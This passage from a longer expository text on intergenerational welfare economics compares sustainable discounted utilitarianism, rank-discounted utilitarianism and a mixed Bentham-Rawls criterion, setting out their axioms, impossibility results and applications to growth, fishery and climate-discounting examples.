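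Whether the society grows at all depends on a test much like the one in the Ramsey economy. The test is how large a permanent gain every later generation could receive if the present generation gave up one unit of consumption, starting from the highest sustainable level. Growth is worthwhile if this gain is greater than ρ, which is 0.25 units per generation when δ = 0.8. Asheim and Mitra express the same condition through a "long-run discount factor", which equals 1/(1 + permanent gain). The society grows at first if this factor is below δ, and otherwise keeps consumption constant from the start.

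The permanent gain is smaller than the return that the next generation alone could receive, because the return on capital declines over time. DU and SDU can therefore disagree about whether to save. Suppose that one unit saved today could provide either 1.3 units to the next generation or a permanent gain of only 0.2 units to every later one. Under DU with δ = 0.8, giving the 1.3 units to the next generation is worth 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 units to the present, so the transfer is an improvement. Under SDU it is not, because the next generation would be better off than everyone who came after it, and its gain would have no weight. The permanent gain does count, but it is below the 0.25 units needed to justify the sacrifice. Under SDU, this society should therefore stop growing at a point where a temporary boom would still be an improvement under DU.

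Any growth ends after a finite number of generations, whereas in the Ramsey economy consumption keeps approaching its limit. The plan is also consistent over time. Each generation that applies SDU to the capital and resources it inherits will want to follow its predecessors' plan, including when to stop growing.

Asheim and Mitra contrast this outcome with two rules that treat generations equally. In this economy, undiscounted utilitarianism leads to unlimited growth, so the gap between the first generations and later ones widens without bound. Leximin refines maximin by using the next-worst-off generation to break ties. It allows no trade-offs between generations, and a society that begins poor may have to stay poor. Under SDU the poor society develops, but inequality between generations stays bounded. The economist Larry Epstein suggested in 1986 that an economy must choose between development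 and equity. Asheim and Mitra conclude that SDU apparently resolves this dilemma, at least in the two kinds of economy they study.

SDU favours a level path only if the resource economy can sustain one. If capital can't replace the resource well enough to keep consumption above zero for ever, SDU ranks all the possible declines equally, whereas DU at least distinguishes a slow decline from a quick one.

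### When the best path dips

In both models the best path under SDU never falls, but Asheim and Mitra point out that it can fall when technology changes over time. A generation may be better off than its immediate successor and still have positive weight, as long as the successor is poor compared with the generations after it.

For example, suppose that δ is 0.5, generation 1 has utility 4, generation 2 has 2, and a discovery then gives every later generation 10. Welfare from generation 2 on is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. This is more than 4, so generation 1 counts as worse off than the future, and the welfare of the whole stream is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.

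Now suppose that generation 1 can help only generation 2, and that each unit of utility it gives up adds one unit to generation 2's. Moving one unit would leave both with 3, which seems fairer, but it would lower welfare from 5 to 4.75 because generation 1 has a weight of 0.5 and generation 2 a weight of 0.25. Both SDU and DU therefore recommend keeping the stream 4, 2, 10, 10, ….

Most people who worry about discounting would probably see this as a flaw. Generation 2 is the poorest, and generation 1 could help it without lowering total utility, but SDU recommends against doing so because later people will be rich. SDU compares the present with the future as a whole, so it protects later generations from a lasting decline more reliably than it protects a single poor generation followed by richer ones. It handled the earlier example of a single poor generation well because the generations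 after it were no richer than those before.

Asheim and Mitra's results for the two growth models still hold, because both models assume a fixed technology. But a society that expects a hard transition followed by great wealth can't assume that SDU will favour a steady path. It has to calculate welfare for the particular stream.

### The objection that growth stops

Economists have often criticised maximin for leading to stagnation, but have paid less attention to the level phase under SDU. A society might reasonably want continual improvement and not just protection against decline. The same criticism applies to SDU once a society is rich enough, although SDU, unlike maximin, allows a poor society to grow first.

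Later work on growth helps to separate what the economy requires from what SDU adds. Cairns and Martinet (2019), in *Growth and Long-Run Sustainability*, study societies that follow some plausible policy, such as a constant rate of growth, without necessarily maximising anything. They define the maximin value at each date as the highest level of utility the society could sustain for ever with its current stocks of capital and natural resources. A society living below this level can invest the difference, which raises the level it can sustain later. Once utility catches up with the maximin value, further growth would be unsustainable.

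They illustrate this with a fishery. The stock S is measured as a share of the largest population the water can support, and it grows by S(1 − S) per unit of time. If overfishing has reduced the stock to 0.1, people can catch 0.09 per unit of time indefinitely. If they catch less for a while, the stock recovers and the sustainable catch rises, peaking at 0.25 when the stock is 0.5. If they increase their catch too quickly, it reaches the sustainable level early, and the long-run catch is lower than it could have been.

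Unlike Cairns and Martinet's analysis, SDU identifies a best path, which depends on the discount rate, ρ. By the same reasoning as in the Ramsey economy, a society starting with a depleted stock should let it recover until the return on leaving one more fish in the water, 1 − 2S, has fallen to ρ. If ρ is a tenth of the fish population's maximum growth rate, recovery stops at a stock of 0.45 and a catch of 0.2475, only 1 percent below the peak. If ρ is half the maximum growth rate, recovery stops at a stock of 0.25, and the catch is 25 percent below the peak.

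A defender of SDU can therefore answer part of the complaint. Growth stops when a further sacrifice would bring later generations too little, and a planner who thinks this happens too early can choose a higher δ. In the invented Ramsey economy, raising δ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases a poor society's long-run consumption from 2 to 4.5, and raising it to 0.99 increases consumption to 49.5. Growth also levels off partly because technology is fixed. If continuing invention kept returns high enough for the DU path to keep rising, SDU would recommend that path too. In the finite-resource economy, however, the end of growth is more of an ethical choice, because unlimited growth is feasible there and undiscounted utilitarianism would select it.

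Raising δ also brings back the problem that discounting was meant to solve, because a poor society then has to make larger sacrifices for much richer successors. SDU does not help in choosing δ for this case, because it works as DU does whenever the future is better off.

Ramsey's original objection also applies there. The society with 16 units of capital could give up one unit of consumption and provide every later generation with an extra eighth of a unit. The total gains would equal the loss after eight generations and keep growing. SDU with δ = 0.8 rejects this sacrifice because the people who would benefit live later. Someone who thinks that date of birth should never matter will object, even though the later generations would be slightly richer than the present one, but someone who mainly fears that the present will leave its successors poorer has less reason to. *Climate policy under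 sustainable discounted utilitarianism* (Dietz and Asheim, 2012) proposed SDU as an alternative to DU for evaluating climate policy, where discounting future gains makes it harder to justify the present costs of cutting emissions.

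## The axioms behind the rule and what they cost

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden derived the second line of the SDU formula, which gives a better-off present no weight, from general principles. They published the full argument in 2012. They kept most of Koopmans' conditions, gave up Independent Present, and added a principle of fairness towards later generations. Every rule that meets these conditions ignores further gains to a present generation that is already better off than the future. The conditions have drawbacks, although some of these apply to any rule that scores streams with numbers.

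### A modest principle of fairness

The added principle is Hammond Equity for the Future. It applies only to streams that are level from the second generation on:

If x > y > v > z, then (y, v, v, …) ≿ (x, z, z, …).

The present generation's sacrifice lowers its level from x to y and raises every later generation's from z to v. The present generation is still better off than later ones, because y is above v. The axiom therefore ranks (7, 5.5, 5.5, …) at least as high as (10, 5, 5, …), but it does not require the sacrifice to make the stream strictly better.

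An egalitarian can accept this axiom because the sacrifice helps everyone who is worse off and narrows the gap between them and the present. A utilitarian who doesn't discount can accept it because the total gain exceeds the loss. If each later generation gains half a unit, the first six make up for the present's loss of 3 units, and the rest add to the surplus. If each gained only a thousandth of a unit, the gains would match the loss after 3,000 generations. DU with δ = 0.9 also ranks the sacrifice as an improvement when the gain is half a unit, but as a change for the worse when the gain is below a third of a unit.

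The axiom is named after the economist Peter Hammond, who proposed a more demanding condition in 1976. Hammond Equity applies to a conflict between two people or two generations, and favours any gain to the worse off, however much the better off loses, provided they don't change places. For example, it favours lowering one generation from 10 to 5.2 to raise another from 5 to 5.1. A utilitarian would refuse, since the loss is 48 times the gain. In *Inequality averse criteria for evaluating infinite utility streams*, Alcantud (2010) therefore regards the original condition as more controversial than the version for the future, which covers only gains to infinitely many generations.

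The weaker axiom also follows from the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, a standard test of aversion to inequality, under which a stream improves when a richer generation transfers some utility to a poorer one, again provided that their ranking doesn't reverse. If the present generation in (10, 5, 5, …) gives half a unit to each of the next six, it ends up with 7 and they end up with 5.5. Each transfer goes from richer to poorer, so the stream improves. Raising every later generation to 5.5 as well harms nobody, so by Monotonicity it can't make the stream worse, and the result is (7, 5.5, 5.5, …). The same construction works for any numbers that fit the axiom, because the planner can always divide the present's loss among enough generations to keep each share at or below v − z.

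The utilitarian agrees only if there will be very many later generations. If only a thousand more will ever live, gains of a thousandth of a unit each add up to 1, which doesn't justify a loss of 3. The 500 million habitable years in Asheim's estimate would hold about 17 million generations of thirty years each. A utilitarian who expects such a future would support the sacrifice for very small gains, but the axiom requires supporting it however small the gains are.

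On its own, Hammond Equity for the Future protects hardly anyone. Alcantud points out that a rule could satisfy it by ranking outcomes only by how well off the third generation is. The axiom has strong implications only when combined with others, above all Independent Future.

### From the axioms to a family of rules

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden combine it with Order, Monotonicity, Independent Future, a restricted form of Continuity, and a minimal condition called Restricted Dominance. Under Restricted Dominance, lowering the first generation's utility in a constant stream makes the stream worse, so (4, 5, 5, …) is worse than (5, 5, 5, …).

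These conditions already determine the ranking when the present is better off. Hammond Equity for the Future implies that (5.2, 5.1, 5.1, …) is at least as good as (10, 5, 5, …), and so are (5.02, 5.01, 5.01, …) and (5.002, 5.001, 5.001, …). Such streams can get arbitrarily close to (5, 5, 5, …), so Continuity implies that (5, 5, 5, …) is also at least as good as (10, 5, 5, …). Monotonicity implies that it can't be better. The two streams are therefore equally good, and the present generation's extra 5 units don't affect the ranking.

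The rest of the formula comes from using constant streams as a yardstick. Every stream is exactly as good as some constant stream, whose level can serve as its welfare. Independent Future then allows the planner to replace everything after the first generation with a constant stream of the same welfare, F, without changing the ranking. All that matters is the pair of numbers u₁ and F, so welfare takes the form

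W = g(u₁, F)

Here g changes without jumps and has these properties:

- it rises when F rises, and never falls when u₁ rises;
- it is below F when u₁ is below F;
- it equals F when u₁ is at or above F.

Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020), in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, derive most of this from only Continuity, Restricted Dominance and Independent Future (which they call stationarity). Adding Hammond Equity for the Future keeps g at F however far the present's utility rises above F.

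Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden call the rules in this family sustainable recursive social welfare functions and prove that one exists for every g of this kind. The rules differ in how much welfare falls when the present is worse off than the future. SDU with δ = 0.8 subtracts 0.2 from F for each unit by which u₁ falls short of F. A hypothetical alternative would subtract 0.2 for each of the first 4 units and 0.4 for each unit beyond that, to give a very poor present more protection. Both rules satisfy all the axioms, but with u₁ = 1 and F = 11, welfare is 9 under SDU and 7.8 under the alternative.

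Choosing SDU from this family therefore takes a further assumption, and keeping Independent Present only for streams that never fall is enough. The invented alternative fails even this restricted condition. Suppose generation 1 goes from 2 to 1 so that generation 2 can go from 2 to 3.5. Under the alternative rule, this change raises the stream's value from 3.92 to 3.96 when everyone later has 5, but lowers it from 9.76 to 9.72 when everyone later has 20. With the restricted condition, Koopmans's argument from overlapping pairs of generations works for streams that never fall and again gives a discounted sum. The stream (u₁, F, F, …) never falls when u₁ is at most F, so this sum determines the first line of the SDU formula. The discount factor and the utility function remain open, as they do under DU.

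### Why Independent Present has to go

Koopmans' full condition requires a conflict between the first two generations to be resolved the same way whatever later generations have. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden reject it because of a case in which generation 1 can accept 1 instead of 2 so that generation 2 has 4 instead of 2. They think this sacrifice can be right if everyone later has 5, but not if everyone later has 2. The table shows how four rules rank the options in both situations, with linear utility and δ = 0.8 for DU and SDU.

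| Rule | (1, 4, 5, 5, …) or (2, 2, 5, 5, …)? | (1, 4, 2, 2, …) or (2, 2, 2, 2, …)? |
|---|---|---|
| DU | Sacrifice, 4.04 to 3.92 | Sacrifice, 2.12 to 2 |
| Undiscounted utilitarianism | Sacrifice, since the first two generations total 5 and not 4 | Sacrifice, for the same reason |
| Leximin | No sacrifice, since the worst-off generation would have 1 and not 2 | No sacrifice, for the same reason |
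| SDU | Sacrifice, 4.04 to 3.92 | No sacrifice, 1.8 to 2 |

Generation 2, with 4, is better off than the future after it, which is worth 2, so under SDU the stream from generation 2 on is worth only 2. Welfare is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. Under DU, the sacrifice scores 0.12 higher in both comparisons because the later generations' utility cancels out.

SDU is the only one of the four rules that gives different answers in the two cases. The argument for this is that the sacrifice moves generation 2 closer to its successors when they have 5, but lifts it above everyone else when they have 2. The argument against is that the first two generations face the same choice in both cases, and nobody from the third generation on gains or loses anything. If someone cares about inequality across the whole stream, the later generations' level is relevant. A utilitarian will think it isn't and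 will accept both sacrifices.

The sacrifice in the first pair is justified under SDU only if δ is above 0.5. With logarithmic utility, generation 1's loss and generation 2's gain are the same size, so the sacrifice would not be justified in either comparison for any δ. SDU would still violate Independent Present in other cases.

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden prove that Koopmans' six conditions and Hammond Equity for the Future can't all hold, so no adjustment of the formula could remove the conflict. This follows because the six conditions imply DU, and DU rejects a large enough sacrifice for a small enough uniform gain. A more direct proof, which uses Restricted Dominance, shows where the argument uses Independent Present.

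The argument about a better-off present shows that (4, 2, 2, …) is exactly as good as (2, 2, 2, …). Independent Future then implies that (1, 4, 2, 2, …) is exactly as good as (1, 2, 2, 2, …), which is worse than (2, 2, 2, 2, …) by Restricted Dominance. Under these axioms, the planner must therefore reject the sacrifice when later generations have 2. The same reasoning applies if generation 2 would get 5 instead of 4, or if generation 1 would keep 1.999 instead of 1.

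Under Independent Present, the planner would have to reject these sacrifices when later generations have 5, too. So (1.999, 5, 5, 5, …) would be worse than (2, 2, 5, 5, …), although generation 1 gives up a thousandth of a unit and generation 2 gains 3 units. The same ranking holds as generation 1's level approaches 2, so Continuity implies that (2, 5, 5, 5, …) is no better than (2, 2, 5, 5, …). Both streams begin with 2, so by Independent Future (5, 5, 5, …) is no better than (2, 5, 5, …). This contradicts Restricted Dominance, which requires (5, 5, 5, …) to be better.

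Dropping any one of the conditions in the next table leaves room for a rule that meets all the rest.

| Condition dropped | A rule that keeps the others |
|---|---|
| Hammond Equity for the Future | DU |
| Independent Present | SDU |
| Independent Future | The lower utility of the first two generations, plus the lowest utility from the third generation on |
| Sensitivity to the present | The lowest level that utility approaches again and again in the long run |
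| Continuity | Some complete rankings that no numerical function represents |

The rules that drop Independent Future or sensitivity are mathematical curiosities that nobody would use for policy. Alcantud credits Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden with showing that the complete rankings exist, and these rankings count every gain to every generation. A planner who wants a usable, continuous rule that meets Koopmans' other conditions must therefore choose between Hammond Equity for the Future and Independent Present.

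Undiscounted utilitarianism satisfies both Hammond Equity for the Future and Independent Present, because it gives up Continuity and leaves some pairs of streams unranked. For a utilitarian, (10, 5, 5, …) is better than (5, 5, 5, …), even though any uniform gain, however small, would justify giving up the extra 5 units. So although both camps can accept Hammond Equity for the Future, its neutral appeal does not extend to what Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden derive from it using Continuity, which a utilitarian has no reason to accept.

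### Gains that count for nothing

Under SDU, (10, 5, 5, …) and (6, 5, 5, …) both have a welfare of 5, even though the first generation has 4 more units in the first stream and nobody is worse off. This violates the strong Pareto principle, under which a stream improves whenever at least one generation gains and none loses.

The economist Kuntal Banerjee proved in 2006 that every numerical rule with Hammond Equity for the Future has this problem, whether or not it is continuous. Suppose that such a rule scored (10, z, z, …) above (6, z, z, …) for every z between 4 and 5. Each z would then have a gap between its two scores. These gaps couldn't overlap, because Hammond Equity for the Future requires (6, 4.6, 4.6, …) to score at least as high as (10, 4.5, 4.5, …), and likewise for any other two values of z. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contained. But there are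 more numbers between 4 and 5 than there are fractions, so no such rule can exist.

Alcantud proves that a numerical rule that also satisfies Independent Future can't always assign higher welfare even when every generation gains. Under SDU, this happens when utility falls toward zero. The stream 10, 5, 2.5, … gives every generation twice as much as 5, 2.5, 1.25, …, but both have a welfare of 0. Because the problem comes from the axioms, a different numerical formula that satisfied both would not avoid it. If every generation gains at least some fixed amount of utility, however, SDU welfare rises by at least that amount.

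The importance of SDU's violation of strong Pareto depends on whether a rich generation can pass on its surplus. Asheim finds that SDU selects an efficient path in the standard growth models, where a generation can turn spare consumption into capital for its successors. He also finds that SDU satisfies strong Pareto among streams that never fall. But if the present generation's surplus is a harvest that will rot, SDU is indifferent between that generation eating it and destroying it.

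A simple repair is to compare streams by SDU welfare first and use DU welfare only to break ties. This ranks (10, 5, 5, …) above (6, 5, 5, …) and keeps both Independent Future and Hammond Equity for the Future. However, Banerjee's theorem shows that no single number can represent the combined ranking. The ranking is also discontinuous, since the smallest lasting gain to the future overrides any loss to a richer present. These drawbacks seem tolerable when the streams are known for certain, but they are more awkward if the planner needs a number to average over uncertain outcomes.

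### Large sacrifices for tiny gains

SDU also ranks (5.002, 5.001, 5.001, …) above (10, 5, 5, …), assigning them values of 5.001 and 5. The present generation gives up nearly half its utility so that each later generation gains a thousandth of a unit. Hammond Equity for the Future requires only that this sacrifice not make the stream worse, but SDU counts it as an improvement.

This resembles the complaint about Heavy saving, except that the richest generation makes the sacrifice instead of the poorest. Its obligation weakens once it is no better off than the others, because its losses then start to count.

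An egalitarian may find this acceptable, but the total gains take 4,998 generations, or about 150,000 years, to match the loss of 4.998. A planner who cares about total utility and doubts that humanity has that long has a serious objection to the ranking. Changing δ doesn't remove the objection, because SDU produces the same ranking for every δ.

### The order of generations still matters

SDU also fails to treat generations equally. In the earlier example with δ = 0.5, swapping the first two generations of the stream 1, 2, 4, 4, … raised the stream's welfare from 2 to 2.25, so it went from ranking below a constant stream of 2.1 to ranking above it.

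The rule can oppose a transfer from a richer generation to a poorer one, as it did when generation 1 had 4, generation 2 had 2 and everyone later had 10. As Asheim acknowledges, SDU doesn't satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, and a utility function that flattens as people get richer isn't enough to make it do so. This weakens the use of Pigou–Dalton to support Hammond Equity for the Future. Someone persuaded by Pigou–Dalton will accept the axiom, but has no reason to settle for a rule that violates Pigou–Dalton.

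### What the impossibility results excuse

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden reply that no numerical rule can avoid all these drawbacks, since none can both count every gain and treat generations equally. Diamond's work established this for continuous rules, and Kaushik Basu and Mitra extended the result to discontinuous ones in 2003. According to Alcantud, it holds even if a generation's utility can take only two values. On this view, it is unfair to reject SDU for lacking a combination of properties that no numerical rule can have.

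The reply is sound but incomplete, because the theorem forces a rule to give up only one of the two properties. DU gives up only equal treatment of generations, and maximin gives up only strong Pareto, which requires counting every gain. SDU gives up both properties, and Diamond, Basu and Mitra's results don't justify giving up both.

Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra come closer to an explanation in later work, where they prove that Independent Future rules out equal treatment even for rules that don't satisfy strong Pareto. The result holds if the rule satisfies Monotonicity and Restricted Dominance and its scores for constant streams aren't too erratic. A numerical example shows how this works for a continuous rule.

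Suppose that a rule treats generations equally and scores (2, 5, 5, 5, …) at 4.4. Then (5, 2, 5, 5, …) also scores 4.4, since it only swaps the first two generations. A first generation with 5 therefore adds nothing to a future worth 4.4. By Monotonicity, a first generation with 4.5 adds nothing either, so (4.5, 2, 5, 5, …) also scores 4.4. Swapping its first two generations gives (2, 4.5, 5, 5, …), which must score below 4.4 because it starts like (2, 5, 5, 5, …) and continues with something worse. The swap therefore changes the score, which contradicts the assumption that the rule treats generations equally.

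Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti showed that allowing more erratic scores helps by constructing a rule with abrupt jumps. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra had conjectured that it wouldn't help.

Strong Pareto is lost for a similar reason. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky requires that neither what happens before some finite date nor what happens in the endlessly distant future should settle every ranking by itself. SDU and the other sustainable recursive rules meet both conditions. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra prove that a continuous numerical rule with Independent Future and strong Pareto must let the near term decide, at least among streams that converge to some level. DU's preference for Depletion over Growth is an example. A planner who won't accept this but wants to keep Continuity and Independent Future has to give up strong Pareto.

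SDU's drawbacks therefore come largely from Independent Future, so the case for SDU depends on the reasons for keeping that condition. The main reason is practical. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra distinguish between time consistency, which means that later planners keep to the original ranking, and time invariance, which means that each generation applies the same rule to the future it faces, whatever happened before. A rule can have both properties only if it satisfies Independent Future.

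Under maximin, if some past generation lived at 2, a planner who keeps the original ranking must treat all futures in which nobody falls below 2 as equally good. A planner who applies maximin only to present and future generations avoids this problem, but may abandon plans that earlier generations made.

This is an advantage of Independent Future, but it hardly seems decisive. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra argue that a rule without this axiom isn't irrational, since a planner can foresee which plans later generations will abandon and choose the best of those they will follow. In some economies the problem doesn't arise. They cite a rule that Zuber and Asheim proposed, which discounts by rank of well-being, treats all generations equally, and satisfies Independent Future only among streams in which well-being never falls. In the Ramsey economy, later generations would have no reason to leave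 the best path under this rule.

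## Two other hybrids: discounting by rank and extra weight on the worst-off generation

SDU satisfies Independent Future but treats generations unequally. In 2012 Stéphane Zuber and Asheim published a rule that gives up Independent Future to treat generations equally. It weights each generation by how well off it is compared with all the others, regardless of its date. Three years earlier, Francisco Alvarez-Cuadrado and Ngo Van Long, economists at McGill University, had proposed a simpler rule that keeps DU and adds a separate term for the worst-off generation. Like SDU, both rules prevent the impoverishment of the distant future in the Depletion stream. They also do more than SDU for a poor generation that lives just before a prosperous future.

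### Discounting by rank

Rank-discounted utilitarianism lines up the generations from worst-off to best-off and then applies DU's weights to the line. Write u[1] for the lowest utility in the stream, u[2] for the next lowest, and so on. Welfare is

W = (1 − δ)(u[1] + δu[2] + δ²u[3] + …)

Here each rank's weight is δ times the weight of the rank before it. With δ = 0.8, the worst-off generation has a weight of 0.2 whether it lives now or in a thousand years. The second worst-off has 0.16, and the third 0.128. In a stream that never falls, ranks and dates match, so the rule gives the same score as DU.

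Economists who study income inequality already use weights of this kind. For example, the welfare function behind the Gini coefficient gives people more weight the lower they rank by income. Zuber and Asheim applied the idea to an endless sequence of generations, which creates a difficulty.

### Streams that cannot be put in order

In the stream (1, 0, 0, …), the generation with 1 must come after all the generations with 0 in the ranking. There are infinitely many of those, so it has no finite rank.

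The extended rule deals with this by using the stream's long-run floor, ℓ, which is the lowest level that utility approaches again and again however far ahead one looks. Only generations below ℓ have a weight of their own:

W = ℓ + (1 − δ)[(u[1] − ℓ) + δ(u[2] − ℓ) + …]

The sum covers only the generations below ℓ. In the stream (6, 3, 5, 5, …), ℓ is 5 and only the second generation is below it. With δ = 0.8, welfare is 5 + 0.2 × (3 − 5) = 4.6, and it would still be 4.6 if the first generation had 5 or 50 instead of 6. In (1, 0, 0, …), ℓ is 0 and no generation is below it, so welfare is 0.

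This zero follows from the rest of the rule. Suppose all but twenty of the generations with 0 rise to 1, which can't make the stream worse. The planner can now rank the generations as twenty 0s followed by endless 1s, and welfare is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 0.01. The original stream can't be worth more than that. Leaving forty generations at 0 lowers the limit to about 0.0001, and leaving more lowers it further towards 0, so the original stream must be worth 0.

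The same reasoning is harsh when good and bad times alternate forever. The stream 3, 5, 3, 5, … has a welfare of 3, and raising every 5 to 50 would not increase it, although half of all generations would gain. SDU gives the same result.

### Which of Koopmans' conditions survive

Zuber and Asheim keep Order, Continuity, Monotonicity and Restricted Dominance for all streams, but they require Independent Present and Independent Future only among streams that never fall. They add Strong Anonymity, under which any reordering of the generations leaves welfare unchanged, even if it moves infinitely many of them. They prove that the extended rank-discounted rules are the only ones that satisfy all these conditions.

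The proof begins with streams that never fall, for which Koopmans' argument again gives a discounted sum. Strong Anonymity then implies that any stream the planner can sort has the same welfare as its sorted version. Monotonicity and Strong Anonymity determine the welfare of the remaining streams in much the same way as for (1, 0, 0, …).

The restriction on Independent Future is the main difference from SDU. Suppose a planner adds the same new generation to the start of two streams. If it is the poorest in both, it takes the first rank and moves every other generation back one place. Their weights all shrink by the same proportion, so the ranking of the two streams doesn't change. But if the new generation ranks in the middle, only the better-off generations move back, and the ranking of the streams can change.

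In return, the rule treats generations equally and still counts any gain to a generation that has only finitely many others below it. It therefore satisfies both equal treatment and the strong Pareto principle among streams that the planner can sort. No numerical rule can satisfy both for all streams.

Outside that group, equal treatment has a cost. Compare these two streams:

- 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 4/5, …
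- 1/4, 1/3, 1/5, 2/3, 1/6, 3/4, …

Every generation is better off in the first stream. But both streams contain the same numbers in a different order, so any rule that satisfies Strong Anonymity must rank them equally.

### Inequality aversion and negative discount rates

Rank discounting satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle in cases where SDU doesn't. When a richer generation transfers something to a poorer one and stays richer, it comes at least one place later in the ranking from poorest to richest, so its weight is at most δ times the poorer generation's. The transfer therefore can't lower welfare as long as an extra unit adds no more utility for the rich than for the poor. Zuber and Asheim show that this condition can be relaxed somewhat. With δ = 0.8, the rule favours such transfers unless an extra unit adds over 25 percent more utility for the richer generation than for the poorer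 one.

Rank discounting changes the meaning of the discount factor. Under DU, someone who cares about equality has reason to lower ρ, so that date of birth matters less, and to raise η, so that extra income for the rich matters less. When incomes are growing, these changes push the discount rate in opposite directions. Under rank discounting, a higher ρ and a higher η both reflect more aversion to inequality, so a more egalitarian society discounts the future more if later generations will be richer.

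If later generations will be poorer, it discounts the future less. The rate at which to discount consumption between the present and generation t is approximately

r = ρ × (rank of generation t − rank of the present) / (t − 1) + ηg

When consumption rises steadily, the ranks differ by t − 1, and the formula is the same as Ramsey's. When generation t is poorer than the present generation, both terms are negative, so r is negative. Under DU the first term is always positive, so r is negative only if consumption falls fast enough.

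In the earlier example, a later generation had half of today's income, and DU's factor of 0.9 cut the value of its £100 from £200 to £180. If that generation ranks just below the present one, rank discounting divides the £200 by 0.9 instead, which gives £222.

The next table applies the formula to the parameters that Zuber and Asheim attribute to Nordhaus (ρ = 1.5 percent, η = 2) and Stern (ρ = 0.1 percent, η = 1), treating each year as a generation. In the second case, consumption falls for some decades, and everyone afterwards is richer than people are today.

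| Rule and parameters | Rate if consumption grows 1% a year | Rate if consumption falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| DU, Nordhaus | 3.5% | −0.5% |
| DU, Stern | 1.1% | −0.9% |
| Rank discounting, Nordhaus | 3.5% | −3.5% |
| Rank discounting, Stern | 1.1% | −1.1% |

With rank discounting, Nordhaus's parameters give the future less weight than Stern's do during growth and far more during a decline. The case for gradual action on climate change then depends on the forecast that later generations will be richer.

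### The same paths in the two growth models

In the Ramsey economy and the finite-resource economy, rank discounting and SDU select the same best path because people in both models can store output without loss. If a path gives some generation more than a later one, the society can save the difference and rearrange the same levels of consumption into rising order. This doesn't change welfare under rank discounting, so the planner can consider only paths on which consumption never falls, where the rule agrees with DU. Zuber and Asheim also show that no path on which consumption falls can tie with the best one, because postponing consumption leaves extra output.

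But the justification for δ differs between the two rules. In the invented Ramsey economy, a society with 1 unit of capital grows if δ is 0.8 but keeps consumption at 1 for ever if δ is 0.5. Under SDU, the society with the lower δ gives later generations too little weight to justify saving. Under rank discounting, it is too averse to inequality to make the first generation poorer than its successors. As δ approaches 0, rank discounting approaches maximin and growth never starts.

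This also gives a new answer to Ramsey's objection. The society with 16 units of capital still refuses to give up one unit for a gain of an eighth to every later generation, but it now refuses because the people who lose would become the poorest, not because the people who gain live later.

The answer is only partly convincing, because the weights depend on the order of the generations and ignore the size of the gaps. Suppose the first generation gave up a hundredth of a unit and every later one gained an eighth as much. The first generation would then have only slightly more than a hundredth of a unit less than the others, who would each have about 4 units. Its loss would still get a weight of 0.2, and everyone else's gain a combined weight of 0.8, so rank discounting would reject this sacrifice too. A utilitarian can fairly doubt that such a small inequality justifies refusing gains whose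 sum is unlimited.

### Adding weight to the worst-off generation

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2009), in *A mixed Bentham-Rawls criterion for intergenerational equity*, proposed a weighted average of DU and maximin:

W = (1 − θ) × DU welfare + θ × lowest utility

The weight θ is between 0 and 1. The name refers to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, and to Rawls.

The proposal modifies an earlier one by Chichilnisky, who added a term to DU for the level that utility approaches in the long run. Her rule protects the distant future, but in the standard growth model it has no best path. The long-run term requires society to build up a large capital stock eventually, but the date doesn't matter. Under DU a smaller stock is better, so it is always better to delay the extra saving a little longer, and a society that keeps delaying never builds up the larger stock. Alvarez-Cuadrado and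 Long avoided this problem by replacing the long-run level of utility with its lowest level at any date.

They defend the mixture with a version of Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. In this version, each party represents a family line. Each would care about both terms, because a family line is like one person, who may discount her own later consumption, but it also consists of many people, the poorest of whom have a special claim. The argument for the second term seems stronger, since someone who discounts her own later consumption bears the loss herself, whereas discounting within a family line harms descendants who had no say.

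The mixed rule does well on the four streams that were problems for DU, maximin and undiscounted utilitarianism. With δ = 0.9 and θ = 0.5, Growth scores 6.70, Heavy saving 5.10, No saving 5 and Depletion 4.73. Unlike SDU and rank discounting, the mixed rule satisfies the strong Pareto principle on all streams, because its DU part counts every gain.

Banerjee's theorem implies that a numerical rule with this property must violate Hammond Equity for the Future. For example, with δ = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, the mixed rule scores (10, 5, 5, …) at 5.5 and (7, 5.1, 5.1, …) at 5.29. It therefore ranks the first stream higher, even though the richer present generation has 3 more units there and every later generation has 0.1 less.

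### What the mixed rule recommends

In a 2007 version of their paper, Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long simulated an economy that accumulates capital, with logarithmic utility, a utility discount rate of 5 percent and θ = 0.5. The table shows consumption as a percentage of its long-run level under DU. The maximin figures for the richer society come from applying the same equations.

| Starting capital, compared with DU's long-run level | Rule | First generation | Long run |
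|---|---|---|---|
| Half | DU | 71 | 100 |
| Half | Mixed | 83 | 100 |
| Half | Maximin | 89 | 89 |
| One and a half times | DU | 129 | 100 |
| One and a half times | Mixed | 128 | 100.5 |
| One and a half times | Maximin | 104 | 104 |

Under the mixed rule, the poor society keeps consumption constant for about five generations while it builds up capital. Consumption then grows towards the same long-run level as under DU. The first three generations have on average 22 percent more welfare than under DU, but consumption takes about eight generations to pass the maximin level, compared with five under DU.

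The rich society follows almost the same path as under DU. Its consumption falls for sixteen generations and then settles only half a percent above DU's long-run level. SDU would follow the DU path for the poor society and the maximin path for the rich one. Compared with SDU, the mixed rule is better for the first generations of a poor society but protects the later generations of a rich one much less.

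Part of the reason is that, at a discount rate of 5 percent, θ = 0.5 gives the worst-off generation only about 5 percent of the total weight rather than half. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long don't scale the discounted sum into an average, so the sum for a constant stream is twenty times its utility. A higher θ raises the level at which the decline stops.

They also simulated a natural resource, such as a forest, that people value both for its harvest and for its own sake. If the society starts with half the stock that DU would reach in the long run, utility stays level for about eighteen generations. Harvests shrink meanwhile, but the growing stock makes up for the loss. If the society starts with four times the long-run DU stock, utility falls for 120 generations before levelling off, at a stock 80 percent larger than under DU.

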